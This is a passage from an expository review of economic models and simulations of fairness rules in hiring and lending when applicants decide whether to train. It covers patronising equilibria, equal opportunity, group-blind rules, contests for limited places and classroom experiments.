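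*Simulating Eutopia* (2026), a simulation of lending, shows a similar pattern with wealth in place of skill. A lending algorithm trained to satisfy equal opportunity met that requirement early and then behaved like one that pursued only profit. An algorithm trained to equalise outcomes closed the wealth gap and kept two thirds of the maximum profit. However, loans can add directly to a borrower's wealth, while a job in the hiring model adds nothing to a person's skill. The lender therefore had more room to narrow the gap by raising the poorer group's wealth.

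### Why ignoring group membership produces more skill

A designer who wants more people to become skilled should ignore group membership, even though it helps predict who is qualified. In group A, 50% of people are qualified, compared with only 40% in group D, so an employer that hires whoever is more likely than not to be qualified would require a higher score from D. The reason to ignore group membership is that applicants cannot change it, as Jung and colleagues point out. The more weight a decision gives to it, the less an applicant can gain by training.

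The next table compares three employers that each gain as much from a good hire as they lose from a bad one. All three set A's bar at 0.5 but differ in how they treat D.

| | Bar for D | D qualified | D hired | Profit per 1,000 applicants from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts to current skills | 0.63 | 37.5% | 32% | 141 |
| Anticipates responses and maximises profit | 0.54 | 39.7% | 41% | 154 |
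| Wants the most qualified people | 0.50 | 40.0% | 45% | 150 |

The reacting employer widens the skill gap by using what it knows about D, and it makes the least money. The anticipating employer treats the groups almost equally but holds D to a slightly higher standard. Equal error rates are exactly optimal only for the employer that aims for skill.

That employer would fail a common test for discrimination, which compares the applicants who were only just hired. At a bar of 0.5, an applicant from A who just clears it has a 50% chance of being qualified, and one from D has a 40% chance. An auditor would conclude that the employer favours D. Jung and colleagues argue that regulators should compare error rates instead, partly because applicants at the margin are hard to identify.

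Whether skill and equal treatment agree depends on what the designer wants. In *Classification in Equilibrium*, Penn and Patty (2025) find that a designer who cares only about classifying people correctly may do best to reward low scores. This discourages the desired behaviour, and when few people comply, nearly everyone is easy to classify. In one of their examples, the best threshold that rewards high scores classifies 85% of people correctly, and 91% comply. The best threshold that rewards low scores classifies 87% correctly, but only 7% comply. A designer with this aim may encourage the behaviour in one group and discourage it in the other.

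Penn and Patty prove that reversed thresholds are never optimal when the designer's payoffs meet certain conditions. An ordinary employer meets them because it earns money from good hires, loses money on bad ones and gets nothing from the people it rejects.

A shortage of jobs is a more realistic complication. Jung and colleagues' proof sets each group's bar separately, which assumes that the employer can hire everyone who clears it. If there were only 400 jobs for the 2,000 applicants, a common bar would have to be about 0.74. At that bar, each job encourages slightly more training in A than in D, so a designer who wanted the most qualified people would set the bars at about 0.73 for A and 0.75 for D. This would add less than one qualified person to the total. The theorem no longer guarantees that equal treatment is the best rule for skill, but here it is still very nearly the best.

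Jung and colleagues extend the crime model by letting police decide which group to search, assuming that officers want as many successful searches as possible. Officers then concentrate on the group with more crime, which deters crime there and evens out the crime rates. The same kind of incentive would have the opposite effect in hiring. Recruiters who want as many successful interviews as possible would concentrate on the group with more qualified people, which would raise the return to training in that group and widen the skill gap.

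### What a richer assessment would change

Somerstep and colleagues attribute the conflict to the employer being able to adjust only the threshold. But using the same score in more complicated ways, such as hiring from certain bands of scores or drawing lots among borderline applicants, would not remove the conflict, because any rule with equal error rates gives both groups the same return.

Equal error rates still mean equal returns to training if an employer replaces one test with ten, as long as the results depend only on whether the applicant is qualified. But if applicants can choose among several skills and the employer's weights determine which ones are rewarded, two groups can have the same error rates and still face different incentives to train.

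## What fairness rules imposed on employers do once applicants respond

When two groups have the same training costs and take the same test, a skill gap between them can last only because employers expect it. A regulator may be able to remove such a gap permanently by making employers treat the groups equally for a while, depending on which kind of equality it demands. Employers will comply in the cheapest way they can find, and applicants will then respond to the new hiring thresholds.

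### Equal hiring rates

The most direct remedy would be to make employers apply the same standard to both groups. Coate and Loury set it aside because a regulator could enforce it only by seeing everything the employer saw about each applicant. Their example is an outsider trying to judge whether two tenure decisions applied the same standard. Hires are easier to check, so they study a rule that makes employers hire the same share of each group.

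Coate and Loury's example of how this can go wrong uses a test with three results. Only qualified people can pass and only unqualified people can fail, but either may get an unclear result. Coate and Loury suggest accuracy figures under which 30% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people get an unclear result. The other numbers here are chosen to meet their conditions. Training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups, the wage is 0.7, and an unqualified hire loses the employer one and a half times what a qualified hire gains it. An employer then breaks even on hiring people with unclear results when half of their group is qualified.

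If employers hire people with unclear results, they hire every qualified applicant and 20% of the unqualified. The return to training is 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.56, so 56% train, which is enough to justify hiring people with unclear results. If employers hire only those who pass, they hire 70% of the qualified and none of the unqualified. The return is then 0.7 × 0.70 = 0.49, so 49% train, which is too few to justify hiring people with unclear results. If A is in the first steady state and D is in the second, employers hire 65% of A and 34% of D.

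Now suppose the regulator requires equal hiring rates and D makes up 5% of applicants. Employers start by hiring members of D whose results were unclear, which costs them almost nothing and raises D's hiring rate to 59%. To narrow the remaining gap by one percentage point, an employer with 10,000 applicants must either reject 95 members of A whose results were unclear or hire five members of D who failed. The 95 are worth hiring on average, and rejecting them would cost the employer more than hiring five people who certainly cannot do the job. The employer therefore keeps the same standard for A and hires some members of D who failed.

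That gives members of D who do not train another way to get the job. At first employers hire about 14% of those who fail, and D's return to training drops to 0.48. Slightly fewer people train than before the policy, so employers have to hire more of those who fail, and the return drops again and settles at 0.44.

| Per 1,000 applicants | Group A | Group D before the rule | Group D under equal hiring rates |
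|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 560 | 490 | 440 |
| Qualified and hired | 560 | 343 | 440 |
| Unqualified and hired | 88 | 0 | 208 |
| All hired | 648 | 343 | 648 |
| Qualified share of the hired | 86% | 100% | 68% |

Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium. Members of D are better off in one respect, since they get nearly twice as many jobs and their average gain after training costs rises from 0.12 to 0.36. But D is less skilled than it was before the policy, and employers correctly believe this. The regulator can never withdraw the policy, because with only 44% of D qualified, employers would go back to hiring only those who pass.

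Equal skills would also be a steady state under the rule, but an unstable one. If employers thought that 55% of D was qualified instead of 56%, they would hire a few people who had failed, slightly fewer than 55% would train, and the qualified share of D would fall towards 44%.

Equal hiring rates can fail to produce equal skills because two different bars can lead to the same hiring rate. A lower bar lets in more people with poor test results, but if it also discourages training, fewer people get good results. Coate and Loury prove that equal hiring rates always end in equal skills if lowering the bar always increases the share of the group that employers hire, after applicants have responded. Equal hiring rates then imply equal bars, and equal bars imply equal skills. As a rule of thumb, they expect the policy to work when the test reveals little about who has trained, or when training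 is a poor investment for the average worker even at the bar that rewards it most.

The continuous test from the earlier examples meets Coate and Loury's condition. If both groups' costs run from 0 to 1 and the wage is 1, a bar of t leads employers to hire a share (1 − t)²(1 + 4t²) of the group, which falls steadily as t rises. Where the condition fails on the lenient side of the peak, Coate and Loury show that a patronising steady state exists for some wages and profits if D is a small enough share of applicants, because patronising a small group costs employers little.

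Even when the policy equalises skills, it may do so by lowering employers' opinion of group A. Coate and Loury mention in a footnote that both groups could then end up worse off.

### Equal opportunity

Zhu looks for a rule that a regulator could safely withdraw. The rule should narrow the gap in hiring rates as soon as it takes effect, and its steady states should be exactly the non-discriminatory ones that the market could sustain without regulation. Requiring equal hiring rates fails the second requirement because it also allows patronising steady states. Zhu proves that equal opportunity (equal true positive rates) meets both requirements.

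Suppose an employer has to hire 75% of the qualified people in each group. The cheapest way is to hire the applicants most likely to be qualified first, which amounts to setting a minimum test score for each group. Because the test works equally well for both groups, the minimum that 75% of qualified applicants meet is the same for D as for A, so the employer also hires equal shares of the unqualified applicants in each group. Training then has the same return in both groups, and since their training costs are also the same, equal shares of them train. The employer would then choose a common minimum score even without the rule, so the rule no longer constrains it.

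This argument assumes that the employer wants profit. An employer with other motives could hire 75% of D by lottery, which would satisfy equal opportunity but give nobody in D a reason to train. Requiring equal error rates would rule out the lottery, and Zhu notes that this stricter rule also meets both requirements. In *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, Patty and Penn (2023) describe the rule's appeal to applicants. If people in both groups want the same things, equal error rates ensure that nobody about to be assessed would prefer to belong to the other group.

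In the three-result example, equal opportunity works, although equal hiring rates did not. Employers already hire every qualified member of A, so the rule requires them to hire every qualified member of D too. They can comply by hiring everyone in D who passes or gets an unclear result. Hiring people who fail would not help, because none of them is qualified. D's return rises to 0.56, and 56% of D trains. Employers would then keep hiring members of D with unclear results even if the regulator withdrew.

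Since nobody can see who is qualified, Zhu calculates the true positive rate from the employer's own predictions. In the two-score example, adding up the predicted chances for D's 1,800 applicants gives 200 qualified people among the high scorers and 100 among the low scorers, so an employer that hires all the high scorers has a true positive rate of two thirds. A regulator can do this calculation by auditing an algorithm's predictions, without knowing anything about wages, training costs or profits, but it can't do it with a manager's private opinions.

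Zhu also proves that small prediction errors lead to only small departures from the intended result. Large errors are harder to dismiss, because an employer that hires nobody from D has no records of how members of D perform, and so no obvious basis for its predictions about them. The model also doesn't cover an employer that distorts its predictions to pass the audit.

### When equal opportunity levels down

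The two-score example shows that ending discrimination does not necessarily help the group it harmed. At the start, half of group A trains and employers hire its high scorers, while a sixth of group D trains and employers hire nobody from it. Under equal opportunity, the employer's only sensible options are to hire the high scorers from both groups or to hire nobody. The worked illustration below assumes 9,000 applicants and counts a good hire as a gain of 1 and a bad hire as a loss of 1.

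| | A is 80% of applicants | A is 20% of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from hiring A's high scorers | 1,200 | 300 |
| Loss from hiring D's high scorers | 300 | 1,200 |
| What the employer does | Hires high scorers from both groups | Hires nobody |
| Share of each group that trains afterwards | 1/2 | 1/6 |

If A is the large group, the employer accepts a loss on D to keep its profit on A. D's return to training rises from zero to a third, half of D trains, and D's high scorers become worth hiring in their own right. If D is the large group, the employer stops hiring A's high scorers to avoid having to hire D's. Members of A lose their reason to train, and the share who do falls to one sixth, the same as in D. The groups are then equal, but withdrawing the rule would change nothing, because employers now have no reason to hire from either.

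Zhu's theorem covers both cases. Zhu describes the first requirement as bringing gains to the discriminated group, but the formal definition requires only that the two hiring rates move closer together within their original range. A drop in A's rate from 50% to zero while D's stays at zero meets that definition. An employer that anticipated applicants' responses would avoid this outcome, but Zhu's employer looks only at current skills.

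Requiring equal hiring rates leads to the same two outcomes in this example. When A is 80% of applicants, the employer still hires half of A and must therefore hire half of D. Only 700 of every 1,800 members of D score high, so it also hires 200 low scorers. This reduces D's return from 0.33 to 0.27, but the return was zero before, and 44% of the next cohort trains. The employer then needs fewer low scorers, 49% of the following cohort trains, and the share of D that trains approaches one half. The regulator could lift the rule after the first cohort, because more than a third of D already trains, which is enough for employers to hire its high scorers willingly. When A is only 20% of applicants, the employer again hires nobody.

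### Hiding group membership

In Coate and Loury's model, a group-blind rule would equalise skills across groups if a regulator could enforce it, because the employer would see only the test score. Real applications also contain clues to the applicant's group. Zhu adds a feature that is unrelated to skill but nearly always reveals the group, and shows that discrimination can then survive under a group-blind rule.

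Suppose the feature is a postcode. Groups A and D are the same size, and 95% of each group lives in its own set of postcodes. An employer that never looks at group membership can still hire high scorers from A's postcodes, where two thirds of high scorers are qualified, and reject everyone from D's postcodes, where only two sevenths of high scorers are. In response, 48% of A and 18% of D train. The employer applies the same rule to everyone, but D is almost as far behind as when the employer used group membership openly.

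Zhu then proves that no rule can meet both requirements if the data leave out group membership. The proof compares two markets. In the first, everyone lives in their own group's postcodes, and employers hire only high scorers from group A's postcodes. In the second, the feature is evidence of skill, such as a certificate. In every group, three quarters of qualified people and three eighths of unqualified people hold it, and employers hire high scorers who have it. The regulator would have to forbid the employers' policy in the first market and allow it in the second, but without group membership the records from the two markets are identical.

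Zhu's alternative is to keep group membership in the data but make the employer score everyone as if they belonged to the same group. If that group is A, the employer treats a high scorer from D as two thirds likely to be qualified, and the postcode stops mattering because it is unrelated to skill among members of A. Zhu finds that this works almost as well as equal opportunity but is more sensitive to errors in the predictions.

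Patty and Penn report more mixed effects from their earlier model of employment, in which hiding group membership can benefit both applicants and the employer, harm both, or help one at the other's expense. The result depends partly on which steady state the market is in.

### A temporary rule at the start of careers

*A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market* (Hu and Chen, 2017) proposes requiring employers to hire the same share of each group for entry-level jobs, but letting them hire whomever they like afterwards. In the paper's model, workers first compete for entry-level jobs in a temporary labour market and later move to a permanent one. Workers who miss out at entry can never get a skilled job.

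Both groups have the same spread of ability, but training costs less in a group whose members have recently done well at work, because they have better access to the resources that education requires. Employers at entry can see how much each applicant has invested in training, but not whether it worked. To hire equal shares of both groups, they accept less training from members of group D. Permanent employers then keep the workers with consistently good records on the job, regardless of group.

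Hu and Chen prove that the two groups converge. Equal hiring rates at entry bring in people of the same ability from both groups, so D's entrants do worse only because fewer of them are qualified. The gap in results is smaller than the gap in qualifications, since some unqualified people do well and some qualified people do badly. If 82% of qualified entrants and 60% of unqualified ones got good results, for example, a ten-point gap in qualifications would become a 2.2-point gap in results. D's next generation then faces training costs closer to A's and trains more. The entry standard for D rises towards A's until employers would hire equal shares even without the rule.

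Using the same entry bar for every group may never start this process. It admits fewer members of D, which keeps the group's record of success low and training expensive for its next generation.

The lower bar for D does not lead to patronising here because employers at entry observe the investment itself instead of a noisy score. Nobody gets an entry-level job without training, and permanent jobs depend only on results. Real entry-level hiring probably does not work this way, because employers cannot observe much of the preparation for a job, such as effort at school. The proof also assumes that a gap in past success never creates a larger gap in qualifications. If training costs depended more strongly on a group's record than this assumption allows, the groups might not converge.

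Hu and Chen also compare the result with outcomes under group-blind hiring and under hiring that uses group membership to predict skill. By their count, when employers want more skilled workers and wages cannot rise further, the temporary rule leaves some members of D better off and nobody worse off. Some members of A lose entry-level jobs, but Hu and Chen count them as no worse off because they would not have got permanent jobs anyway. This ignores the wages they would have earned in the entry-level jobs.

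### Gaps that close slowly or reopen

A temporary rule can have a lasting effect only if nothing recreates the gap afterwards. Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, study this in a model with no training decision. In each generation, two identical groups compete for places in a programme, such as college, that improves the chance of success of those it admits. The programme takes successful people first and admits equally successful people from both groups at the same rate, so it satisfies equal error rates in every generation.

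If the programme is the only source of advantage, the groups return to equality on average, but this can take a long time. In one of their settings, the programme has places for 30% of the population and 90% of those admitted succeed. Their equations imply that a gap near the steady state then halves about every five generations. If only half of those admitted succeeded, the gap would more than halve each generation. An old gap therefore lasts longer when the programme does more for the people it admits.

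Chance also creates new gaps, especially in small groups. With 100 people in each group and places for a tenth of the population, the largest gap over 100 generations averaged about ten percentage points. Pokharel and colleagues mention promotion within a firm as a case where numbers are small enough for this to matter.

The outcome changes if being ahead brings a group further benefits. Pokharel and colleagues give rejected members of the leading group a small extra chance of success, which might come from contacts with successful people in their group. With an extra chance of three percentage points in the setting above, about 35% of the leading group and 20% of the trailing group are successful in the long run. With 15 points, nobody in the trailing group is. If a regulator made the groups equal and then withdrew, chance would soon put one of them ahead and the extra benefit would keep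 it there.

### When training costs differ too

Zhu's theorem is consistent with the earlier finding that equal error rates leave the groups with unequal skills when training costs differ. Both results rest on equal returns to training, which produce equal skills only if the groups have the same costs, as Zhu assumes.

A real gap can have both causes. Suppose that in the two-score example a given return raises the share of D who train by only four fifths as much as it raises the share of A, and that A is 80% of applicants. Before the regulator steps in, half of A and a sixth of D train, a gap of 33 points. Equal opportunity raises D's return to a third, and 43% of D trains. Employers will now hire D's high scorers voluntarily, so the regulator can withdraw. But a gap of seven points remains, and no rule that keeps this return equal for both groups will remove it.

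Coate and Loury show that pushing towards equal hiring rates can widen a skill gap of this second kind. If both groups face lenient bars, even a modest push widens it, because lowering D's bar discourages its members from training, while raising A's encourages its members to train. In an example with the continuous test, training costs run up to 1 in A and 1.25 in D, a good hire earns the employer 5, and a bad one costs it 1. Without regulation, the bars settle at 0.25 for A and 0.29 for D. If a mild version of the rule moves them to 0.26 and 0.27, the gap in hiring rates narrows from six points to four, but the gap in skills widens from five points to seven. If both bars had started on the strict side of the peak, the same kind of policy would have narrowed both gaps.

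Hu and Chen's model lies between these cases. Its groups have different training costs because they have done differently at work in the past, so a hiring rule can gradually remove the difference. The model might describe a group whose members lack contacts or money because earlier generations could not get good jobs, but not one whose members live far from the nearest college, unless better jobs allowed them to move.

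## Groups that are assessed less accurately or expect less from the job

Two groups with the same training costs can still train at different rates if one gets a lower return from training. This happens if the employer is less accurate at distinguishing that group's qualified members from its unqualified ones, or if the group's members expect less from the job.

In the running example, the wage is 1 and training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in both groups. The employer hires 75% of A's qualified applicants and 25% of its unqualified ones, so the return to training is 0.50 and half of A trains. Suppose the employer built its software from the CVs of past recruits, nearly all from A, and the software misses some of the ways qualified applicants from D describe their work. It still passes 25% of D's unqualified applicants, but only 65% of the qualified ones. The return in D is therefore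 0.40, and 40% of D trains. Someone whose training cost is 0.45 would train as a member of A but not as a member of D.

Because the groups have the same costs, equal error rates would also make them equally skilled, though the skilled share would depend on how the employer equalized the rates. Better software that passed 75% of D's qualified applicants would raise D's skilled share to 50%. The employer could also keep the old software and equalize the rates by turning away some of A's qualified applicants, but A's skilled share would then fall to 40%.

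### Which errors discourage training

Accuracy differs between groups in practice. *Misperception and Informativeness in Statistical Discrimination* (Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that scores on the SAT, a US college admission test, predict academic ability less well for poorer students than for richer ones. In an experiment in *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025), people judged whether candidates were above or below a bar, knowing that good candidates were more common in some groups than in others. They classified 83% of typical candidates correctly but only 76% of untypical ones (good candidates from weaker groups and poor candidates from stronger groups). They made more mistakes about untypical candidates when the groups differed.

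These errors are unfair to good candidates from D, but they don't necessarily lower D's return from training relative to A's. If those averages held in both groups, the employer would hire 76% of D's qualified applicants and 17% of its unqualified ones, against 83% and 24% in A. Training would then raise an applicant's chance of being hired by 59 points in either group, so both groups would have the same reason to train.

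### How the rule and the applicants adjust to each other

*The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) extends Coate and Loury's model to groups whose applications look different even when their skills are the same. The employer can use any number of features, such as test scores, degrees and reference letters, but by default it applies one rule to everyone.

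In each round, the employer picks the rule that earns the most from both groups combined, given their current qualification rates. A new batch of applicants then decides whether to train, given that rule, and the employer uses the resulting qualification rates in the next round.

If some rule identifies every qualified person in both groups without error, the only steady state in which anyone trains is the best one possible. The employer earns the most with this rule whatever share of applicants is qualified, so it never has a reason to switch. The return to training is then the full wage. With a wage of 0.6 and training costs between 0 and 1, 60% of each group trains.

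Small assessment errors reduce training only slightly. Suppose that, for a single group, some rule hires at least 98% of qualified applicants and at most 2% of unqualified ones, that a bad hire costs the employer as much as a good one earns, and that between 20% and 80% of the group is qualified at the start. Liu and colleagues' theorem then implies that at least 54% of the group trains in the long run, compared with 60% under a perfect rule. The employer might prefer a different rule, but only one that earns at least as much, which limits how inaccurate it can be.

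### One rule for groups that differ

Problems arise when each group has a perfect hiring rule but the rules differ. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, everybody takes a test scored from 0 to 1, and group A scores higher than group D at the same level of skill, perhaps because its members can afford coaching. Qualified applicants score above 0.8 in group A and above 0.4 in group D, and unqualified applicants score below those thresholds. The wage is 0.6, costs run from 0 to 1, the groups are the same size, and a bad hire costs as much as a good hire earns.

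| Bar | D qualified | A qualified | D hired | A hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 for everyone | 60% | 30% | 60% | 65% |
| 0.57 for everyone | 43% | 43% | 31% | 59% |
| 0.80 for everyone | 20% | 60% | 7% | 60% |
| 0.40 for D, 0.80 for A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A bar of 0.4 is exactly right for D, but it lets in half of A's unqualified members, which halves A's return to training. A bar of 0.8 is exactly right for A, but it shuts out two thirds of D's qualified members. Among applicants who score between 0.4 and 0.8, everyone from D is qualified and no one from A is, so lowering the bar adds qualified hires from D and unqualified hires from A. The employer therefore settles at one of these two bars, both of which are stable, depending on how many people are initially qualified. If half of A is qualified, the employer settles at 0.8 when 30% of D is qualified and at 0.4 when 40% is.

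At the middle bar, the two groups are equally skilled under a group-blind rule, but their error rates are very different. The employer hires 71% of D's qualified members and none of its unqualified ones, while in A it hires all the qualified members and 29% of the unqualified ones, so A gets nearly twice as many jobs. This state also wouldn't last, because the employer would lower the bar to 0.4 if slightly more members of D trained one year and raise it to 0.8 if slightly fewer did.

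The wage matters too. Below about 0.55, only the strict bar is a stable outcome, and above about 0.69, only the lenient one is.

This can happen even when the test itself favours neither group, as Liu and colleagues' other example shows. Each applicant has many features, and the two groups are symmetric except that a different weighting of the features identifies the qualified members of each. If the two weightings are 45 degrees apart, a rule made for one group hires 75% of the other's qualified members and 25% of its unqualified ones. With the wage at 0.6, 60% of the group the rule was made for trains, compared with 30% of the other.

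If a good hire earns the employer more than a bad one costs, the employer fits the rule to whichever group has more qualified members, and that group stays ahead. A compromise rule would get 45% of both groups to train, but even the smallest lead for either group would end the compromise. The employer has no reason to preserve it, because it earns more when the rule fits one group. If a bad hire costs more than a good one earns, the employer fits the rule to the group with fewer qualified members, because most of the bad hires would come from that group. That group then overtakes the other, the employer switches, and the two groups swap places every round.

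### Separate rules and training subsidies

The first of two remedies that Liu and colleagues consider, shown in the last row of the table, is to give each group its own hiring rule. When a perfect rule exists for each group, this leaves no group less skilled than under a common rule and makes at least one more skilled. Here, using different thresholds makes the groups equal on every measure: hiring rates, error rates, predictive value and skills.

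The guarantee no longer holds when no rule can assess a group well. Separate rules then let the employer act on a low opinion of D, and D's response confirms that opinion. A common rule can protect a group that the employer would not hire from on the group's own record. In the earlier two-score example, an employer with separate rules hires nobody from D, and only a sixth of D trains. If A made up 80% of applicants and the employer had to use one rule, it would hire high scorers from both groups, and half of D would train.

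The second remedy is to subsidise training, which matters most when a group has both a badly fitting rule and higher costs. In the mirror-image example, suppose D's costs run up to 2.5 instead of 1. Even a rule made for D would get only 24% of D to train, compared with 30% of A. The employer would therefore return to the rule made for A, under which 60% of A and 12% of D train. This is now the only steady state in which anyone trains.

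A subsidy that brought D's highest cost down to 1.5 would raise D's training rate whichever rule the market settled on. Under the rule made for A, 20% of D would train. The subsidy would also make the rule made for D stable again. Under that rule, 40% of D and 30% of A would train, which is half of A's rate before the subsidy.

When hiring rules are inaccurate, Liu and colleagues can prove only that lower costs always create a steady state with a higher qualification rate than the old one, but the market may not reach the new state.

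### A simulation with credit scores

Liu and colleagues used lending data to test the remedies on realistic scores. The US Federal Reserve had published summary statistics on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, broken down by race and by whether the person later fell at least 90 days behind on a debt. In every racial group, the scores of people who repaid overlapped heavily with those of people who didn't, so no rule could come close to separating them perfectly. Liu and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each set of scores, then simulated a bank that keeps updating its lending rule and applicants who decide whether to become better able to repay, for instance by taking job training.

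When costs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, separate rules raised the qualification rates of white and Asian applicants and lowered those of Black and Hispanic applicants, all by less than three percentage points. The effects were much larger in simulations of only Asian and Hispanic applicants, where costs clustered around two values. If the starting qualification rate was too low or too high, separate rules left one of the two groups training far less than it would have under a common rule. Because Liu and colleagues chose those clusters so that a group could get stuck, the result shows that this can happen with real score distributions, but not that it is common.

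The subsidy simulation lowered the average cost for Black applicants and kept it at 0.6 for everyone else. The qualification rate of Black applicants rose under both common and separate rules. Large subsidies reduced the rates of other groups, and once the average cost for Black applicants fell below 0.35, their rate began to fall too. With separate rules and an average cost of 0.30, their rate kept cycling.

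The simulations use real credit scores, but nobody observed these people deciding whether to become creditworthy. Liu and colleagues point out that a sound borrower can default because of an economic shock. They also assume the lender knows its error rates for everyone, including the people it turned down. They warn against reading the simulations as policy advice.

### Competition for a fixed number of places

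So far, the employer could hire everyone who met its standard. When places are limited, noisier assessment can have the opposite effect on effort. *Fairness in Selection Problems with Strategic Candidates* (Emelianov, Gast and Loiseau, 2022) models candidates who choose how hard to work and an employer that hires a fixed share of them. Quality depends on effort plus luck, and the employer's measure of quality is noisier for one group. If effort is equally hard for both groups and the reward for being hired is large, the noisily assessed group works harder on average and takes most of the places. When the groups are the same size and there are places for 60% of candidates, the employer hires nearly all of the noisily assessed group and only about 20% of the other.

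This happens because the employer in the model knows how much effort each candidate made and relies on it more when its measure of quality is poor. A candidate from the less accurately assessed group can almost guarantee a place by working hard. A candidate from the other group may work hard but still be of low quality through bad luck, and the employer is more likely to detect it. If the employer ignored group membership and ranked everyone by the raw measure, the result for the two groups would reverse. Emelianov and colleagues build on an older model by Lundberg and Startz, which has no fixed number of places and pays people according to their estimated skill. In that model, the less accurately assessed group makes less effort.

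In Emelianov and colleagues' model of hiring as a contest, if effort is easier for one group than for the other and the reward is large enough, that group works harder and wins more places, no matter how inaccurately it is assessed. Requiring equal hiring rates usually brings the two groups' average effort closer together, and it can also raise the quality of the people selected.

### When one group expects less from the job

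A group may also train less because the job seems worth less to its members. If members of D value the job at 0.8 instead of 1, a common bar of 0.5 gives them a return of 0.40, and 40% of them train, even though the test is equally accurate for both groups.

Celis, Huang and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategic Costs of Perceived Bias in Fair Selection* how competition magnifies such differences. They mention persistent pay gaps as one reason for lower expectations; in the US, women earned 83.1% of what men earned in 2021. Another reason is that chatbots have given different salary and job advice to people with identical qualifications from different groups. People with few alternatives may instead value a place more.

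In their contest, a share c of candidates gets a place. The employer measures merit perfectly and picks the best, ignoring group membership. In the simplest version, merit is just effort. The value of a place varies evenly between 0 and 1 among members of A, and between 0 and ρ among members of D, who make up a share α of the candidates. With many candidates, a single level of effort t is enough to win. Everyone who values a place at more than t makes that effort and gets in, and everyone else makes none. The number of people willing to pay t must equal the number of places, so

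(1 − α)(1 − t) + α(1 − t/ρ) = c, which gives t = ρ(1 − c)/(ρ(1 − α) + α).

Suppose the groups are the same size, one candidate in ten gets a place, and D values places 10% less, so ρ is 0.9. Then t is about 0.85. In A, 14.7% value a place that highly, but only 5.3% do in D, so D's hiring rate is 64% lower than A's. The gap is this large because competition pushes t so high that only the keenest candidates in either group find the effort worthwhile, and few members of D are that keen. If ρ fell to 0.8, nobody from D would compete. To meet the 80% rule with one place for every ten candidates, ρ would have to be at least 0.976. To meet it with ρ at 0.8, at least half of all candidates would have to get a place.

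Celis and colleagues apply the formula to JEE Advanced 2024, the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Of 139,180 male candidates, 28.9% passed, compared with 19.4% of 41,020 female candidates, so the female pass rate was 0.671 times the male rate. The model reproduces this ratio if women value passing about 88% as much as men do.

This figure is an inference from the pass rates, and no one asked the candidates what passing was worth to them. It depends on the assumption that women and men have the same starting ability and the same cost of effort, so that the whole gap comes from expected value. The pass rates are equally consistent with women valuing success as much as men but having a 13% higher cost per unit of effort, for example because they have less access to coaching. Celis and colleagues acknowledge that perceived value cannot be observed directly and that estimating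 it remains an open problem.

### More places or better prospects

If the estimate were right, the organisers could raise the ratio for this exam to 0.8 by passing 38% of candidates instead of 27%, or by raising the perceived value for women from 88% to 93% of men's. The two changes would affect skill differently. Passing more candidates would reduce the effort needed to pass, and t would fall from 0.71 to 0.60, although total effort would rise because more people would compete. Raising the perceived value for women would increase t slightly, to 0.72.

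Celis and colleagues compare how burdensome the routes are. They measure the burden of adding places by the drop in t and assume a burden for raising perceived value. Adding places is less burdensome for target ratios up to 0.92, and raising perceived value is less burdensome above that. The switching point depends on the assumed burden, and it moved to 0.87 when they changed the selection rate and the group sizes.

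A third option is to reserve places so that both groups have the same hiring rate. In the example with ρ at 0.9 and one place for every ten candidates, the winning effort would then be 0.90 in A and 0.81 in D. Average effort in D would nearly double, but D's successful candidates would still be 10% less skilled than A's because their group values the job 10% less.

### The same gap with three causes

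Suppose half of A trains and 40% of D does. Any of the following could be the reason.

| What differs in D | Highest training cost | Qualified hired | Unqualified hired | Value of the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training costs | 1.25 | 75% | 25% | 1 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 65% | 25% | 1 |
| Expected reward | 1 | 75% | 25% | 0.8 |

An employer that could measure its error rates would recognise the second case. It could not tell the first from the third, because in both the error rates are equal and fewer people in D are qualified. To tell those two apart, it would have to find out what training costs applicants and what they expect to earn.

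Paying a fifth of D's training costs would raise D to 50% in all three cases, but it would fully solve the problem only in the first. If the test is less accurate for D, qualified members of D would still be less likely to get the job than qualified members of A, so the employer needs a better test for D.

More accurate measurement can widen the pay gap between groups, as Escudé and colleagues show in a model where skills are fixed and pay depends on what employers believe. In one of their examples, half of each group is highly skilled, but employers think three quarters of one group and one quarter of the other are. Employers can assign workers to an ordinary task or to a demanding one, where skilled workers produce much more and unskilled workers do damage. Raising the accuracy of a skills test from 70% to 80% widens the gap in average pay from 1.50 to 1.58, because employers become surer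 about high scorers from the favoured group but still don't trust high scorers from the other group with the demanding task. At 90% they do, and the gap falls to 0.96. A modest improvement in a test could therefore widen the difference in expected rewards, even if a larger improvement would narrow it.

If members of D expect less from the job, the remedy depends on whether they are right. If they underestimate what the job pays, showing them what earlier recruits from D earn may be enough. If those recruits earn 20% less than recruits from A, a training subsidy would make D as skilled as A, but the job would still pay D less. A promise of equal pay would encourage training only if applicants believed it.

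## Measured effects of selection rules on training and education

The models in the preceding sections assume that people decide whether to train by comparing the cost with the return. This is hard to check in a real labour market, where researchers seldom know what training costs each person or how accurately employers judge applicants. In a laboratory game, researchers can set both and observe who pays to train.

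### Coate and Loury's model as a game

*Experience-Based Discrimination* (Fryer, Goeree and Holt, 2005) describes a classroom version of Coate and Loury's model in which students become employers, purple workers or green workers at random. The colours mean nothing at first, but an employer who has bad luck with a few purple workers may stop hiring them, and purple workers may then stop training.

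This can happen in the game, but it usually doesn't. The teaching site Vecon Lab notes in *Statistical Discrimination* that outcomes with no difference between the colours are also common in class. *Discrimination in the Labor Market* (de Haan, Offerman and Sloof, 2011) reports that Fryer and colleagues found hardly any systematic discrimination.

De Haan and colleagues then ran their own version with 144 students in Amsterdam, who played 50 rounds for money in groups of twelve. A worker who got the job earned 150 points, worth one euro cent each, and training costs were spread evenly between 0 and 100 points. The test gave a high score to 75% of workers who had trained and 25% of those who hadn't, so an employer who hired exactly the high scorers would have the same error rates as in the running example. The return to training would then be 150 × 0.50 = 75 points, so 75% of workers should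 train. But there would also be a steady state in which employers hired only one colour and workers of the other colour never trained.

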